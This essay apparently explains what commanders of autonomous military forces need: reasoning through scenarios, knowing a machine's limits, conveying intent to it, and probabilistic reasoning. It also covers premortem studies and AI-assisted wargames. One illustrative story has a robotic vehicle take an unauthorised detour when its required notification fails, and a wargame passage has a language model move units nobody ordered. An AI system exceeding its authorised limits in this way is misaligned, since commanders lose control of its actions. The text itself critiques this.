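# Skills for Commanding Autonomous and AI-Enabled Forces: Reasoning, Communicating with Machines and Judging Probability

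## What commanders of autonomous forces are said to need, and why

Armed forces now use machines that act for some time without a person directing them, such as underwater vehicles that patrol alone, cyber defences that respond to an intrusion, and swarms of small drones. An officer still commands such a force and answers for what it does. Since at least 2019, a small literature, mostly Australian and American, has addressed what that officer must know and be able to do beyond what a traditional command education supplies. The fullest short answer is a list of five abilities in *Meaningful Human Command*, by the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2023). Neither her list nor the rival proposals come from a study of commanders at work, so for now readers have to judge them mostly by the arguments given for them.

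### A patrol out of contact

Suppose a naval commander sends several uncrewed underwater vehicles on a surveillance patrol lasting weeks and cannot reach them for most of that time. Nearly all of the patrol will be uneventful, but Devitt notes that a vehicle might damage a protected reef or stray into another state's territorial waters. She also imagines an autonomous vessel near a stranded ship with Australian citizens aboard. The commander has to decide before the vessel leaves whether it should help if doing so would give away its position, because no one can consult the commander at the time. On Devitt's account, the commander is as responsible for inaction as for action, even if the vessel sails past because no one thought of the case.

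A cyber defence that strikes back within milliseconds poses the opposite difficulty. The commander may have a perfect connection and plenty of data, but the exchange will be over before anyone has read any of it.

Both machines are autonomous systems. Devitt, adapting a US Department of Defense directive on weapons, defines an autonomous system as one that, once activated, can act without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. An autonomous weapon is an autonomous system that can also select and engage targets. A decision support system offers assessments or recommendations, which a person accepts or rejects. Devitt's example is Lattice, a product of the defence company Anduril. Some support software makes no recommendations. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a chapter that shares its main title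 with Devitt's, describes a system that merges many sensor feeds into one picture for the commander. The system still affects what the commander decides, because the decision starts from that picture.

The military phrase "command and control" combines two separate ideas. Under the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and to lead. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, and it concerns carrying out orders. In the patrol case, the commander keeps command when the underwater vehicles drop out of contact but loses most of the control. Armies have long accepted this loss of control with human subordinates. Most Western forces profess "mission command", in which subordinates learn what to achieve and why, and then decide for themselves how. Command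 intent connects the commander's aims to those decisions. It is a short statement of the operation's purpose, its limits and the end state the commander wants.

Both kinds of machine may attach a probability to what they report. Suppose the software on a patrol vessel reports "fishing boat, 90%" 200 times. If 180 of those contacts turn out to be fishing boats, the reports are well calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches how often they are correct. If only 140 are, the real rate is 70% and the software is overconfident. A commander who trusted the stated probability would expect 20 errors and get 60. Well-calibrated reports can still be unhelpful. If 40% of all contacts in an area are fishing boats, software that reports a 40% probability of "fishing boat" for every contact is perfectly calibrated but does not help the commander tell fishing boats from other contacts.

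### Devitt's argument

Devitt begins with the conditions philosophers commonly place on moral responsibility. A person must have autonomy, meaning that the decision is their own. They must also know the circumstances, be able to foresee the likely consequences, and be capable of acting on their intentions. Someone who was coerced, could not have foreseen the outcome, or could not have acted otherwise is not to blame. The law also requires an adequate connection between person and machine, so that an identifiable human directs the machine's activities and is accountable for them.

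Devitt draws on Kant and Mill to discuss the autonomy of the commander, not of the machine. From Mill she takes the point that people can accept advice and still decide for themselves, provided they make the final judgment by their own reasoning. A commander who follows a machine out of automation bias, trusting it more than its accuracy warrants, does not meet that condition. She says that such a commander has abdicated their duty, as has one who was coerced or manipulated. This grouping is awkward because coercion normally excuses people, whereas a commander who approves recommendations without scrutiny is usually blameworthy. A theory on which carelessness removes responsibility would reward careless commanders.

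Devitt names three situations in which a human overseer struggles: many machines acting in parallel, machines that act very fast, and machines that act very slowly. A swarm makes too many simultaneous decisions for anyone to follow, so the overseer first loses knowledge of what is happening. With fast machines, overseers come to feel that they do not know what is going on and could not intervene anyway. They may then hold back even when things are going badly, to avoid blame. With slow machines, their attention fades, and so does their sense of causing events. In each case, the person nominally in charge may lack autonomy, knowledge or capability when something goes wrong.

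Training can make commanders quicker, she says, but only up to a point. Soldiers can drill the decision to give first aid before pressing on with an objective, and fighter pilots can drill precise responses. But no drill speeds up the slow, reflective deliberation one would want behind a decision to use force. She draws on psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive "type 1" thinking and slow "type 2" thinking, but notes that it is controversial and says her argument does not depend on the mechanism.

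Since commanders cannot deliberate faster during a deployment, Devitt proposes that they do it beforehand. They would rehearse with the machine in simulation, with fast behaviour slowed down and slow behaviour sped up to a pace that people can follow. They would then sign an advance control directive, which sets out what the machine is and is not authorised to do while out of reach. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want should they become unable to decide. She acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes faster than plans do. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to functions for which planning works, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. This only partly answers the objection, because war changes at least as fast as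 illness, and a machine may not be able to notice, as a doctor can, that its directive is outdated.

The list of abilities follows from the plan. Somebody has to do all this rehearsing, foreseeing and authorising, and the familiar command skills (political, strategic and tactical knowledge, and legal, safety and ethical reasoning) do not quite cover it. Devitt adds five:

1. reasoning in complex hypothetical scenarios;
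2. knowing what the AI and the machines can do, including how they reason, their main programs and set "plays", their backups, their manoeuvres and the conditions under which they halt;
3. communicating with machines, which means both conveying command intent to them and taking in their reports on their own status and confidence;
4. understanding the causal chains that link human and machine actions;
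5. probabilistic reasoning.

Four of the five are general abilities that an officer could carry from one posting to the next, but knowledge of the machine is specific to particular equipment and goes out of date with it. The five also depend on each other, since a commander who cannot reason about probability will get little from a machine's confidence report. Devitt sets no standard for any of them. She leaves each nation to decide how much training is enough, and suggests that suitable tests might serve as benchmarks if somebody could establish them.

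### A different temperament

Devitt goes further and suggests that the work may suit a different sort of person, whom she calls the autonomy commander. She contrasts this person with the commander described by Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Three writers for the Australian Army had condensed Clausewitz's requirements into eight qualities, and Devitt goes through them one at a time.

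| Clausewitz's quality | Devitt's judgement for the autonomy commander |
|---|---|
| Courage in the face of danger | Unnecessary, as the commander would not be in danger |
| Courage to accept responsibility for effects on people | Still critical |
| Discriminating judgement amid uncertainty and misinformation | Still critical |
| Resilience of mind | Perhaps less important, because the planning is slow and deliberate |
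| Presence of mind in the face of the unexpected | Still relevant; slowed-down rehearsal should improve training for it |
| Will to overcome resistance within one's own organisation | Diminished |
| Energy to endure prolonged resistance | Diminished |
| Self-control | Diminished |

In place of the traits she drops, she wants commanders to be open to experts from other disciplines, mentally agile in weighing complex future actions, and persistent enough to sit through many hours of simulation with an eye for detail. The Clausewitzian commander thrives in the tempo of battle, among people and with information pouring in, whereas the commander of autonomous forces thrives on taking time, adjusting risk settings, consulting, and writing down decision trees.

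This is the most speculative part of the proposal, and it depends heavily on the first row of the table. An officer who signs a directive at a desk ashore is safe, but an infantry officer whose platoon includes a robotic vehicle may have to give it orders under fire. Devitt leaves open whether the same officer would write the directive and then fight the battle, and expects the answer to vary with the mission. If it is usually the same officer, the armed forces need officers who have both temperaments, and the contrast between the two loses most of its practical use.

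Devitt also leaves unclear whether mental agility about future actions can be taught. She counts it among the innate qualities, and puts probabilistic reasoning, systems thinking and risk analysis among the skills that training can supply. Yet this agility is very close to the first of her five abilities, reasoning in hypothetical scenarios, which she wants commanders to practise in simulation. The distinction matters because an army has to select people for the qualities it cannot teach.

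### The view that the commander's talent still decides

*Command and control in modern warfare* (Chambers, Smith and Rees 2017), an occasional paper for the Australian Army, takes a more traditional view. It argues that the commander's experience, talent and expertise separate good command and control from bad, and that they show in quick, appropriate and intuitive judgements amid the confusion of war. In a passage that Devitt quotes, it says that "these qualities transcend technology, systems, processes, and the size of the staff". Devitt summarises the position as saying that the commander remains the X factor, despite heavier spending on personnel, information technology and data collection. The paper recommends that the army invest in broad tactical experience, mentors and professional education. It was the first in a series meant to improve army leadership, and the Australian Army Research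 Centre's introduction to it says that nothing is more important to an army than the standard of its leaders. An institution with that mission was unlikely to publish the opposite conclusion, though this does not make the paper's conclusion wrong.

Devitt accommodates the view by adding to it. She assumes that officers must study the profession of arms throughout their careers, and her list of trainable skills begins with military history, ethics, strategy, leadership and operational experience. Her five abilities are in addition to these. She also wants professional education to include war games with the new technologies, in which instructors can evaluate a commander's decisions. In effect, commanders would still use intuition in battle but would deliberate beforehand when authorising machines.

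The accommodation is less complete than it looks. An experienced commander's intuition comes from years of dealing with people, and there is reason to doubt that it carries over to machines. If it does not, the talent that Chambers and colleagues prize does not transcend technology. It may even mislead commanders by making them confident in a machine that works nothing like the people they have commanded.

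### Two lists for people who work with machines

Dubrow and Orvis (2019) start from that worry in *Human-Machine Teaming*, a paper for I/ITSEC, a large American conference on military training and simulation. They argue that people are biased to expect machines to act like humans, and that coordination breaks down when the machines do not. Hepworth and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its algorithm weighs familiar data, and the soldiers begin to treat it like a loyal dog.

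To counter the bias, Dubrow and Orvis draw on research on human teams, especially cross-cultural ones. They name eight general attributes and say whether an organisation should select people for each one, train it, or do both. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience are for selection only. Perspective taking, adaptability, tolerance for ambiguity, cognitive flexibility and propensity to trust can be both selected for and trained. A team can also learn three things specific to it: a shared model of who does what and when, clarity about roles, and agreed ways of communicating. Dubrow and Orvis also point out that software changes, sometimes from one day to the next, and that its users may not know what changed or why. A commander's knowledge of a system can therefore become outdated without warning.

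Some of these attributes look wrong for a commander. Dubrow and Orvis recommend agreeable people partly because they may accept an AI's suggestions without fully understanding how it reached them. That might be harmless in a warehouse, but in an officer who is answerable for the use of force it is close to automation bias. Devitt asks for the reverse, a commander who is sceptical when appropriate and who neither overtrusts nor undertrusts. Dubrow and Orvis also want people to judge critically whether the technology is acting as intended. They present the whole list as hypotheses and say that a study could test whether teams with these attributes do better. They say little about orders and legal responsibility because their subject is a teammate rather than a commander.

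*There's no "I" in HAT* (human-agent team), a later paper for the same conference by Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, argues that no single list of skills can fit every machine, because the skills a person needs depend on how much responsibility the machine has, including how risky its tasks are, and on how complex the team is. Anyone who works with such a machine should understand what it can do. As its responsibility grows, the person also needs adaptability, perspective taking, a part in its development, and "calibrated trust", which is trust in proportion to the machine's real capabilities and limits. Calibrated trust describes the person's reliance on the machine, whereas calibration in the statistical sense used above describes the machine's reports. A person can have calibrated trust in a poorly calibrated machine by learning to discount its overconfident reports.

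Rebensky and colleagues also single out performance monitoring. Too little of it lets mistakes through, and too much uses up attention that the person needs elsewhere. The skill presupposes that there is something to monitor, so it is of little help while the underwater vehicles are out of contact, which is the situation that drives Devitt's whole argument. On the other hand they offer something she does not, a procedure for working out which skills a given job requires. It has seven steps:

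1. describe the team's tasks;
2. separate the human's tasks from the machine's;
3. list the ways in which members must help one another;
4. establish which tasks depend on which, and how person and machine will interact;
5. pick out the critical tasks;
6. identify the skills and characteristics those tasks require;
7. link these back to the team's goals, then train or select for them.

Using this method in a real command post could replace a philosopher's list of skills with one based on observation. The paper describes the method but does not apply it to commanders, and its own recommendations come from earlier literature.

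Unlike these two papers, Devitt names probabilistic reasoning and causal chains. Both papers say much more than she does about how working beside a machine affects a person's habits and expectations.

### Mission command for machines

Two further proposals start from military doctrine. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), a student monograph at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Major Curtis Michael asks how the Army's seven principles of mission command would apply to autonomous weapons. The principles are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. He considers two imagined futures, one with few restraints on such weapons and one in which American policy keeps them under tighter or looser control. In his view, trust holds the other principles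 together, and the less supervision a weapon will have, the more testing it needs before anyone can trust it.

Michael adds risk to the skills lists. Intent and mission orders express how much risk a commander will accept, which determines how much initiative the machine has. He expects that as machines replace crews and fewer of one's own soldiers are exposed, the risks of escalation and of harm to civilians will come to dominate the calculation. His account, which rests on scenario planning, better describes what the commander must decide than what would make a person good at deciding it. The monograph reports one piece of evidence about people, a limited survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of troops who direct air strikes from the ground. These troops saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely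 to prefer them. Michael infers that experience may help to resolve the distrust. He may be right, but the survey measured preference for drones, which does not indicate skill in using them.

Hepworth and colleagues make the broadest case. For years the debate about autonomous weapons has centred on "meaningful human control", which they define as a supervisory relationship with direct oversight and the power to intervene. They object that this needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam, and sacrifices the speed for which militaries want autonomy. They add that it does not match how armed forces assign responsibility, which is through command. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", under which a machine acts on its own within a human commander's intent.

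They took the phrase from Devitt and acknowledge that they use it differently. Devitt's commander authorises well-bounded actions in advance for a range of scenarios, whereas theirs delegates authority, much as to a human subordinate, and leaves the machine to work out the actions. A story they wrote to illustrate the idea shows how much this difference matters. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft cannot reach the unit, and the commander tells a robotic ground vehicle to carry the casualty to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the middle one and tells the vehicle to notify him with a recommendation if a deviation would lengthen the journey by more than 5%. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway because the purpose of the mission was to save the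 soldier's life, and the commander approves afterwards.

Under Devitt's scheme a machine can do only what the directive authorises, so the vehicle would have had no authority to go on unless the commander had foreseen a blocked track and a dead radio together. A commander using this scheme therefore needs to be good at imagining contingencies, while one who gives a machine broad discretion needs to be good at stating purposes and priorities, and at knowing how that particular machine will interpret them. A directive can omit the case that occurs, and a machine with broad discretion can break a limit that the commander meant to be absolute.

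The evidence for the more permissive approach is thin. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker judged that risk acceptance carried over to machines, that mutual trust did not, and that shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative carried over only in part. Hepworth and colleagues agree about trust, since a machine cannot trust anyone back, but judge that the other four do carry over, with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They cite recent progress in AI, but much of their support comes from the story, in which the vehicle understands its orders because they wrote it that way. They do not list the skills a commander needs either. They say that commanders would need realistic training with the machines to learn their limits, and that a commander must understand what a robot can and cannot do before issuing any intent to it.

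## Learning a machine's limits and reasoning through hypothetical scenarios

A commander who authorises a machine's actions in advance has to work out which situations it could meet and what it would do in each. Devitt does not break this work into steps, but the rehearsals she asks for imply an order. The commander first learns what the makers built and tested the machine for, when it halts and where it fails. The commander then lists the conditions on this mission that could differ from the tests and builds scenarios from them, changing one condition at a time and then several at once. For each scenario, the commander asks what the machine would do and what would follow, and uses the answers to decide where the machine must stop and where it should not be sent at all.

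A navy might want to send an unarmed, uncrewed survey vessel along a coast for three weeks to measure water depth. The vessel may run into fog, lose communications, come close to a neighbouring state's territorial waters, or meet a small boat that has broken down with people aboard.

### What the vessel can and cannot do

Suppose the manufacturer's documents and test reports describe the vessel as follows. It runs parallel survey lines at four knots and steers around anything its radar or camera detects. Fibreglass boats give a weak radar echo, so it depends on the camera to find them. In fog it slows to two knots. If it loses contact with its operator for ten minutes, it abandons the survey and heads in a straight line for a rendezvous point. If it loses its position fix, it stops its engine. The manufacturer tested it for forty days in a sheltered bay, in clear weather, with an operator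 in contact throughout.

*AI for Military Decision Making*, an April 2025 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supplies good questions for reviewing such a file. The brief concerns software that advises commanders, but its questions about scope and data apply just as well to a vessel that steers itself.

CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Forty clear days in a bay are therefore weak evidence of how the vessel will perform in fog on an open coast. CSET also separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which there are no accurate models or directly observable data. The commander can calculate how far the vessel will drift in a known current, but not what the crew of a foreign patrol boat will do when they find it. Better software will not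 remove all of that uncertainty. A loosely defined purpose is another hazard. If someone suggests that the vessel also watch fishing boats, the test reports no longer cover the whole job.

CSET warns that military data are often scarce or skewed, for instance by where the sensors happened to be. The survey vessel's record is probably skewed too, since engineers seldom take a prototype out in fog. If so, an absence of accidents in fog would mean only that the vessel had hardly ever sailed in fog.

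Test results also tend to overstate how well a machine will perform. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, cites the naval tactician Wayne Hughes, who observed that people consistently overestimate weapons before using them in a conflict. Although a survey vessel is not a weapon, its commander should still allow a margin for error in its test results. The commander also has to recheck the file after every software update, because Dubrow and Orvis warn of unexplained changes.

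Devitt suggests that the officer who signs for the machine needs to know it intimately, while senior leaders can manage with a summary of its main decision points and the limits of the mission.

### Changing one condition, then two

Each of the four conditions looks manageable on its own. In fog, the vessel takes twice as long to complete each line. Without communications, it returns home. Near the boundary, it turns at the end of each line, half a nautical mile short of foreign waters. When it meets a stranded boat in clear weather, it steers around the boat and transmits a picture, and an operator who is watching can call the coastguard.

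Four conditions make six pairs, and several of these are worse than either condition alone.

| Conditions together | What the vessel would do | What would follow | Commander's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, lost communications | Head for the rendezvous at two knots | It arrives late and nobody ashore knows why | Accept |
| Fog, boundary | Turn short of the boundary as usual | Nothing, while it has a position fix | Accept |
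| Fog, stranded boat | Possibly detect nothing | It may hit the boat, or pass people who need help | Stop in fog wherever small boats are common |
| Lost communications, boundary | Take the straight line to the rendezvous | From the northernmost survey lines, that course crosses foreign waters | Do not send it to those lines until someone has changed the route |
| Lost communications, stranded boat | Steer around the boat and go home with the picture stored on board | Nobody ashore learns of the boat for hours | Decide beforehand whether it should stay and signal |
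| Boundary, stranded boat | Steer around the boat on whichever side is clear | The detour may take it over the boundary | Stop rather than cross |

If a naval vessel full of survey equipment loses communications near the boundary, it can enter another country's waters, because the makers designed its return route without the boundary in mind. Neither condition is harmful alone, since the vessel can safely lose communications in the middle of the survey area or work near the boundary with an operator in contact. The law of the sea lets foreign ships pass through territorial waters but not survey them, and the neighbouring state may not believe that the vessel had stopped surveying. A third condition can make the outcome worse. If the vessel lost communications in fog near a stranded boat, it could run the boat down, and nobody would know until somebody saw the damage.

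Commanders need to examine halting as carefully as any other behaviour. A vessel that stops its engine drifts, and a half-knot current towards the boundary carries it one nautical mile in two hours. If the nearest recovery boat is twelve hours away, the vessel needs six nautical miles of clear water on that side to stop safely. The northernmost lines leave it half a nautical mile, so a recovery boat would have to reach it within an hour. The commander therefore has to keep a boat close by, fit an anchor that works at that depth, or give up those lines.

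The stranded boat poses a different sort of problem, Devitt's dilemma between pursuing the mission and helping people in danger. Better engineering would not settle it, but the commander can put the answer in the vessel's written permissions.

### Which of 1,024 cases to examine

Four yes-or-no conditions give 16 combinations, including the one in which nothing goes wrong, and each further condition doubles the number. Adding heavy seas, a low battery, salt on the camera, fishing nets, a failed position fix and a foreign patrol boat coming to investigate makes ten conditions and 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. A commander who spent twenty minutes on each would need 341 hours, or more than eight working weeks. That count treats a condition such as fog as either present or absent. If each condition had three degrees, there would be 59,049 combinations, and still more if the order of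 events mattered.

Devitt does not say how to choose among combinations. A commander could sensibly start with the case with no problems, the ten cases with one problem each, and the 45 pairs. These 56 cases would take about 19 hours, less if the commander strikes out pairs that cannot occur or make no difference. The pairs that need the most attention are those in which one condition removes whatever made the other safe. For example, fog blinds the camera needed to avoid small boats, and a lost link cuts off the operator needed to manage an odd encounter. The commander can then try some of the 120 triples, wherever a pair has already turned out badly or the harm would be grave. A few random combinations are worth adding because the planner's judgment of what matters shaped all the other choices.

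Software testers use a much shorter method. With ten yes-or-no conditions, six well-chosen cases are enough for every pair of conditions to appear in all four possible states: both present, both absent, and each present without the other. In the standard construction, one case has no problems and each of the other five has six problems at once. That suits a computer looking for crashes, but a person watching six things go wrong together will have trouble seeing why the vessel failed.

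A computer could also run all 1,024 cases overnight and give the commander the bad ones in the morning. Devitt suggests a similar approach for swarms, in which engineers would test them in simulation at full speed and then show people the spread of results. But someone has to define what counts as bad. Software that scores the vessel on collisions will record the case of the stranded boat as a success, because the vessel steered around it.

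### Rehearsing in normal time

Some of the cases a commander chooses will be too long or too fast to watch in real time. A three-week survey is nearly all uneventful, and a cyber defence may finish in a third of a second. For both, Devitt recommends normal-time simulation, in which the commander rehearses at a human pace. Slowed a thousandfold, a 300-millisecond exchange takes five minutes, so the commander can stop at each decision and ask how likely the machine's assessment of the situation was to be right.

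Speeding up a slow mission takes more care. At sixty times real speed, the survey takes a little over eight hours, but a four-minute encounter with a stranded boat lasts only four seconds. Playback therefore has to run fast through the empty stretches and slow down when something changes. Devitt proposes the same approach for the logbook of an autonomous vessel, which could condense uneventful time into short entries and draw attention to change or ambiguity. Her example is the Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surface vessel in Australian service, which operates autonomously for long periods and switches to remote operation when collision avoidance needs a person.

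The commander would do this with a team. Devitt's team includes legal advisers, experts in simulation, decision science and the technology, and people with operational experience. For the survey vessel, the lawyer would probably ask about the boundary, and the engineer would probably know about the straight line home.

The case for normal time is plausible but indirect. Devitt cites research on how boredom and low engagement impair attention, but acknowledges that simulation studies have mostly examined people in real time. Those studies recommend better interfaces and a different division of tasks rather than a change of pace. A commander who has calmly followed a slowed-down cyber exchange may also overestimate their ability to supervise a real one. And a rehearsal can show how the vessel actually behaves only if the simulation runs the vessel's own control software. An approximation of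 that software may not reproduce behaviour such as the straight line home.

### What imagining failure does to a plan

Most of the experiments on this kind of reasoning concern the premortem, a method from the psychologist Gary Klein. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered them all. The leader uses these reasons to strengthen the plan. Klein gives the example of a military project to build software for air-campaign planners, in which a team member who had said nothing until then revealed that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field.

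According to Collins, in *The premortem*, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Someone who would have listed ten ways for the survey to fail might therefore list thirteen, and the extra three could be worthless. People who recommend premortems often cite the 30% figure, and Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* misreports it as an improvement in the ability to "correctly identify reasons" for outcomes.

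A 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, is much closer to what a commander would want to know. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Every team received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to list risks and changes. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at finding the rare and damaging risks that had caught out the real project the scenario drew on. The evidence is good, but it comes from one scenario and between 17 and 25 teams.

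Other experiments measured how a premortem affects confidence in a plan. Veinott and colleagues gave 178 students a plan for locking down a university during an influenza outbreak, and the premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to evaluate a university's response to a computer security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups did no better than individuals, so a commander without a team can still use the method.

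Psychologists have repeatedly shown that imagining or explaining a hypothetical outcome makes people rate it as more likely. A premortem may lower confidence partly through this bias, which is useful if the planners were overconfident but harmful if the plan was sound. A commander who spends an afternoon imagining the collision in fog may come to believe that collisions are common, and become too cautious about fog in waters where no small boats go. One precaution is to imagine the competing outcomes in the same detail, including the one where the vessel finishes its survey without incident. Another is to use scenarios only to identify what could happen, and to take the probabilities from weather records and test data.

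People do not always act on the problems they list in a premortem. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with a total of 68 members. On average, a team found 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons involved excessive complexity, but few teams simplified their games. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports four studies, conducted with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, in which 2,345 people made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made participants less confident and more inclined to blame failure on the weather or bad luck than on their own skill or effort, but did not lead them to take more action to improve their results.

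These were individuals working on personal goals, and a command staff may behave differently. But a survey commander could easily make the same mistake. When listing causes of a collision, the useful entry is the decision to send a vessel that needs its camera into a foggy fishing ground, but the commander might write only "fog", which looks like a complete explanation because nobody can control it. The most direct military evidence is more encouraging. US Army cadets in timed field exercises committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach when they used a shortened premortem than when they used a standard military method of checking plans, and the premortem took no longer.

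### Wargames with an AI model

Staff colleges have begun to use language models to produce scenarios, or to work out their consequences, much faster than people can. At the US Army Command and General Staff College, 32 officers fought an imaginary Indo-Pacific campaign on 12 November 2025 with a model as umpire. According to *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by two instructors and four of the students, the officers entered each unit's task, purpose and location in a spreadsheet. The model, which had the scenario, doctrine and tables of missile effectiveness, returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, fuel and intelligence. The officers checked and corrected the result before continuing.

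The AI-assisted officers completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand managed one or two. According to the article, they also identified 40% more risks and branches (alternative ways the campaign might develop). On the sixth turn, the model detected a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed.

The 40% has the same weakness as Klein's 30%. It is based on a count of risks and branches, and the article does not identify who counted them or whether anyone judged their quality. It also omits the size of the comparison teams and how the college assigned officers to them. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, the Army's official account, uses a different comparison, an average of about two turns per exercise day in games with dice. The gain in speed is large on either measure. The article also equates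 the nine turns with 900 manual ones, because the model ran hundreds of random trials within each turn. Such trials show how much luck matters under a given set of assumptions, but they do not introduce conditions that nobody listed.

The officers raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the density of missile salvoes, stopped it from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move, and reminded it of the situation when it ran out of memory. They recognised these limits in practice with only two hours of formal instruction in using the model. However, each turn allowed only 60 to 90 seconds for a validation huddle, and one person reading at a normal speed needs three to five minutes to read the model's text. Unless the officers read it beforehand or divided it among themselves, some errors will have gone unnoticed.

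In other cases the model hindered the players. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team turned to Donovan, a planning tool then running OpenAI's GPT-4o, as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took half an hour to notice, and even then one objected, "The machine said it was okay." In another exercise that month, on a Chinese cyberattack, neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models by their design cannot reason about the unprecedented. One omission is weak evidence for that, especially since the students also missed Taiwan and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. Their advice is still sound. They recommend thinking about the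 problem before consulting the model, and testing models to failure in training before relying on them in operations. In the survey vessel scenario, the commander should therefore write a list of conditions before asking the model to add to it.

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students had access to a language model in four planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found from surveys and usage records that students used it mostly in the early, exploratory stage and when working outside their own specialism. An artillery officer was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a supply planner. This is a natural way to use the model, but it means people consult it most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, likewise expects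 the risk of dependence to be greatest among less experienced users.

In an Air Force experiment in September 2025, AI tools from six companies competed with American, Canadian and British personnel on problems that included protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Judges rated 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the human plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). This compares the best of six tools with the people as a whole. Most of those people knew air operations but faced problems from several domains, under deliberate stress, with about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing to absorb. The company behind the winning tool had reworked all the briefing data into a form its software could use. Unlike the best tools, the people forgot or misremembered the briefing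 when time ran short. A commander can use the tools' recall by having a model hold a vessel's whole test file and search every scenario for a condition the file does not cover.

These exercises measured what a person and a model produced together during the exercise, but none tested whether officers reasoned better afterwards without the model.

### Clausewitz's objection

Clausewitz thought it impossible to build a model of war that a commander could rely on at any time, because talent and genius operate outside the rules. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, draws three reasons from him. Numbers don't measure courage or the will to fight, the enemy reacts to whatever one does, and information in war is often wrong. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, added that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Devitt quotes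 both men and recalls that a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War. These arguments seem to count against having a commander ashore work from a list of 56 cases.

There is reason not to use the list of scenarios as a forecast, but a scenario can be a poor prediction and still show where a machine stops being safe. The survey vessel needs six miles of clear water before it can safely stop. That distance follows from the current and the time a recovery boat takes to arrive, so it does not depend on predicting whether or when the vessel's position fix will fail. Similarly, the vessel's straight line home crosses a boundary however the mission unfolds. Clausewitz allowed theory a similar use. On Gallitelli's reading, he wanted it to educate future commanders and form their judgement, and objected only when people turned it into a formula.

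The reply is strongest where CSET's physical predictions apply and weaker where an opponent can influence events. Fog would arrive only by chance when the vessel is near the boundary, but an opponent with a jammer can cut its communications at exactly that moment. An opponent who studies the vessel will look for the combination that its commander dismissed as improbable. For any condition an opponent can cause, the commander should therefore choose cases by how much harm they would do and give little weight to how often they have happened before.

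Scenarios cannot reveal where the vessel would fail in a case that no one imagined, so the commander needs cruder precautions as well. The commander can send the vessel out for three days at a time instead of three weeks, keep it further from the boundary than the calculations require, and have a crewed boat near enough to fetch it. These precautions cost money, reduce survey time, and give up some of the independence for which the navy bought the vessel.

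## Writing orders for a machine that will act unsupervised

The commander must still turn the conclusions from the scenarios into an order for the survey vessel. A first draft might read: "Survey the coast over the next three weeks. Stay out of foreign waters, take care in bad weather, help anyone in difficulty if you can, and come home if anything goes wrong." A competent lieutenant could carry out this order because the lieutenant already knows much of what it leaves out. The lieutenant knows that the survey is for a supply ship that will use the inshore channel next month, so the channel comes first. The lieutenant also knows that the ban on foreign waters applies on the way home, and that two anglers in a dinghy are not in difficulty just because they are not moving.

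Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, trace such knowledge to education and shared experience. Officers who have played the same decision games and rehearsed together have common reference points, which allow a short order to work. Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could convey intent to a swarm in the same way if its algorithm had those reference points, and they want the US Army to build an inventory of them as data. They do not show that this would work, and much of what officers share is hard to record because nobody thinks to mention it.

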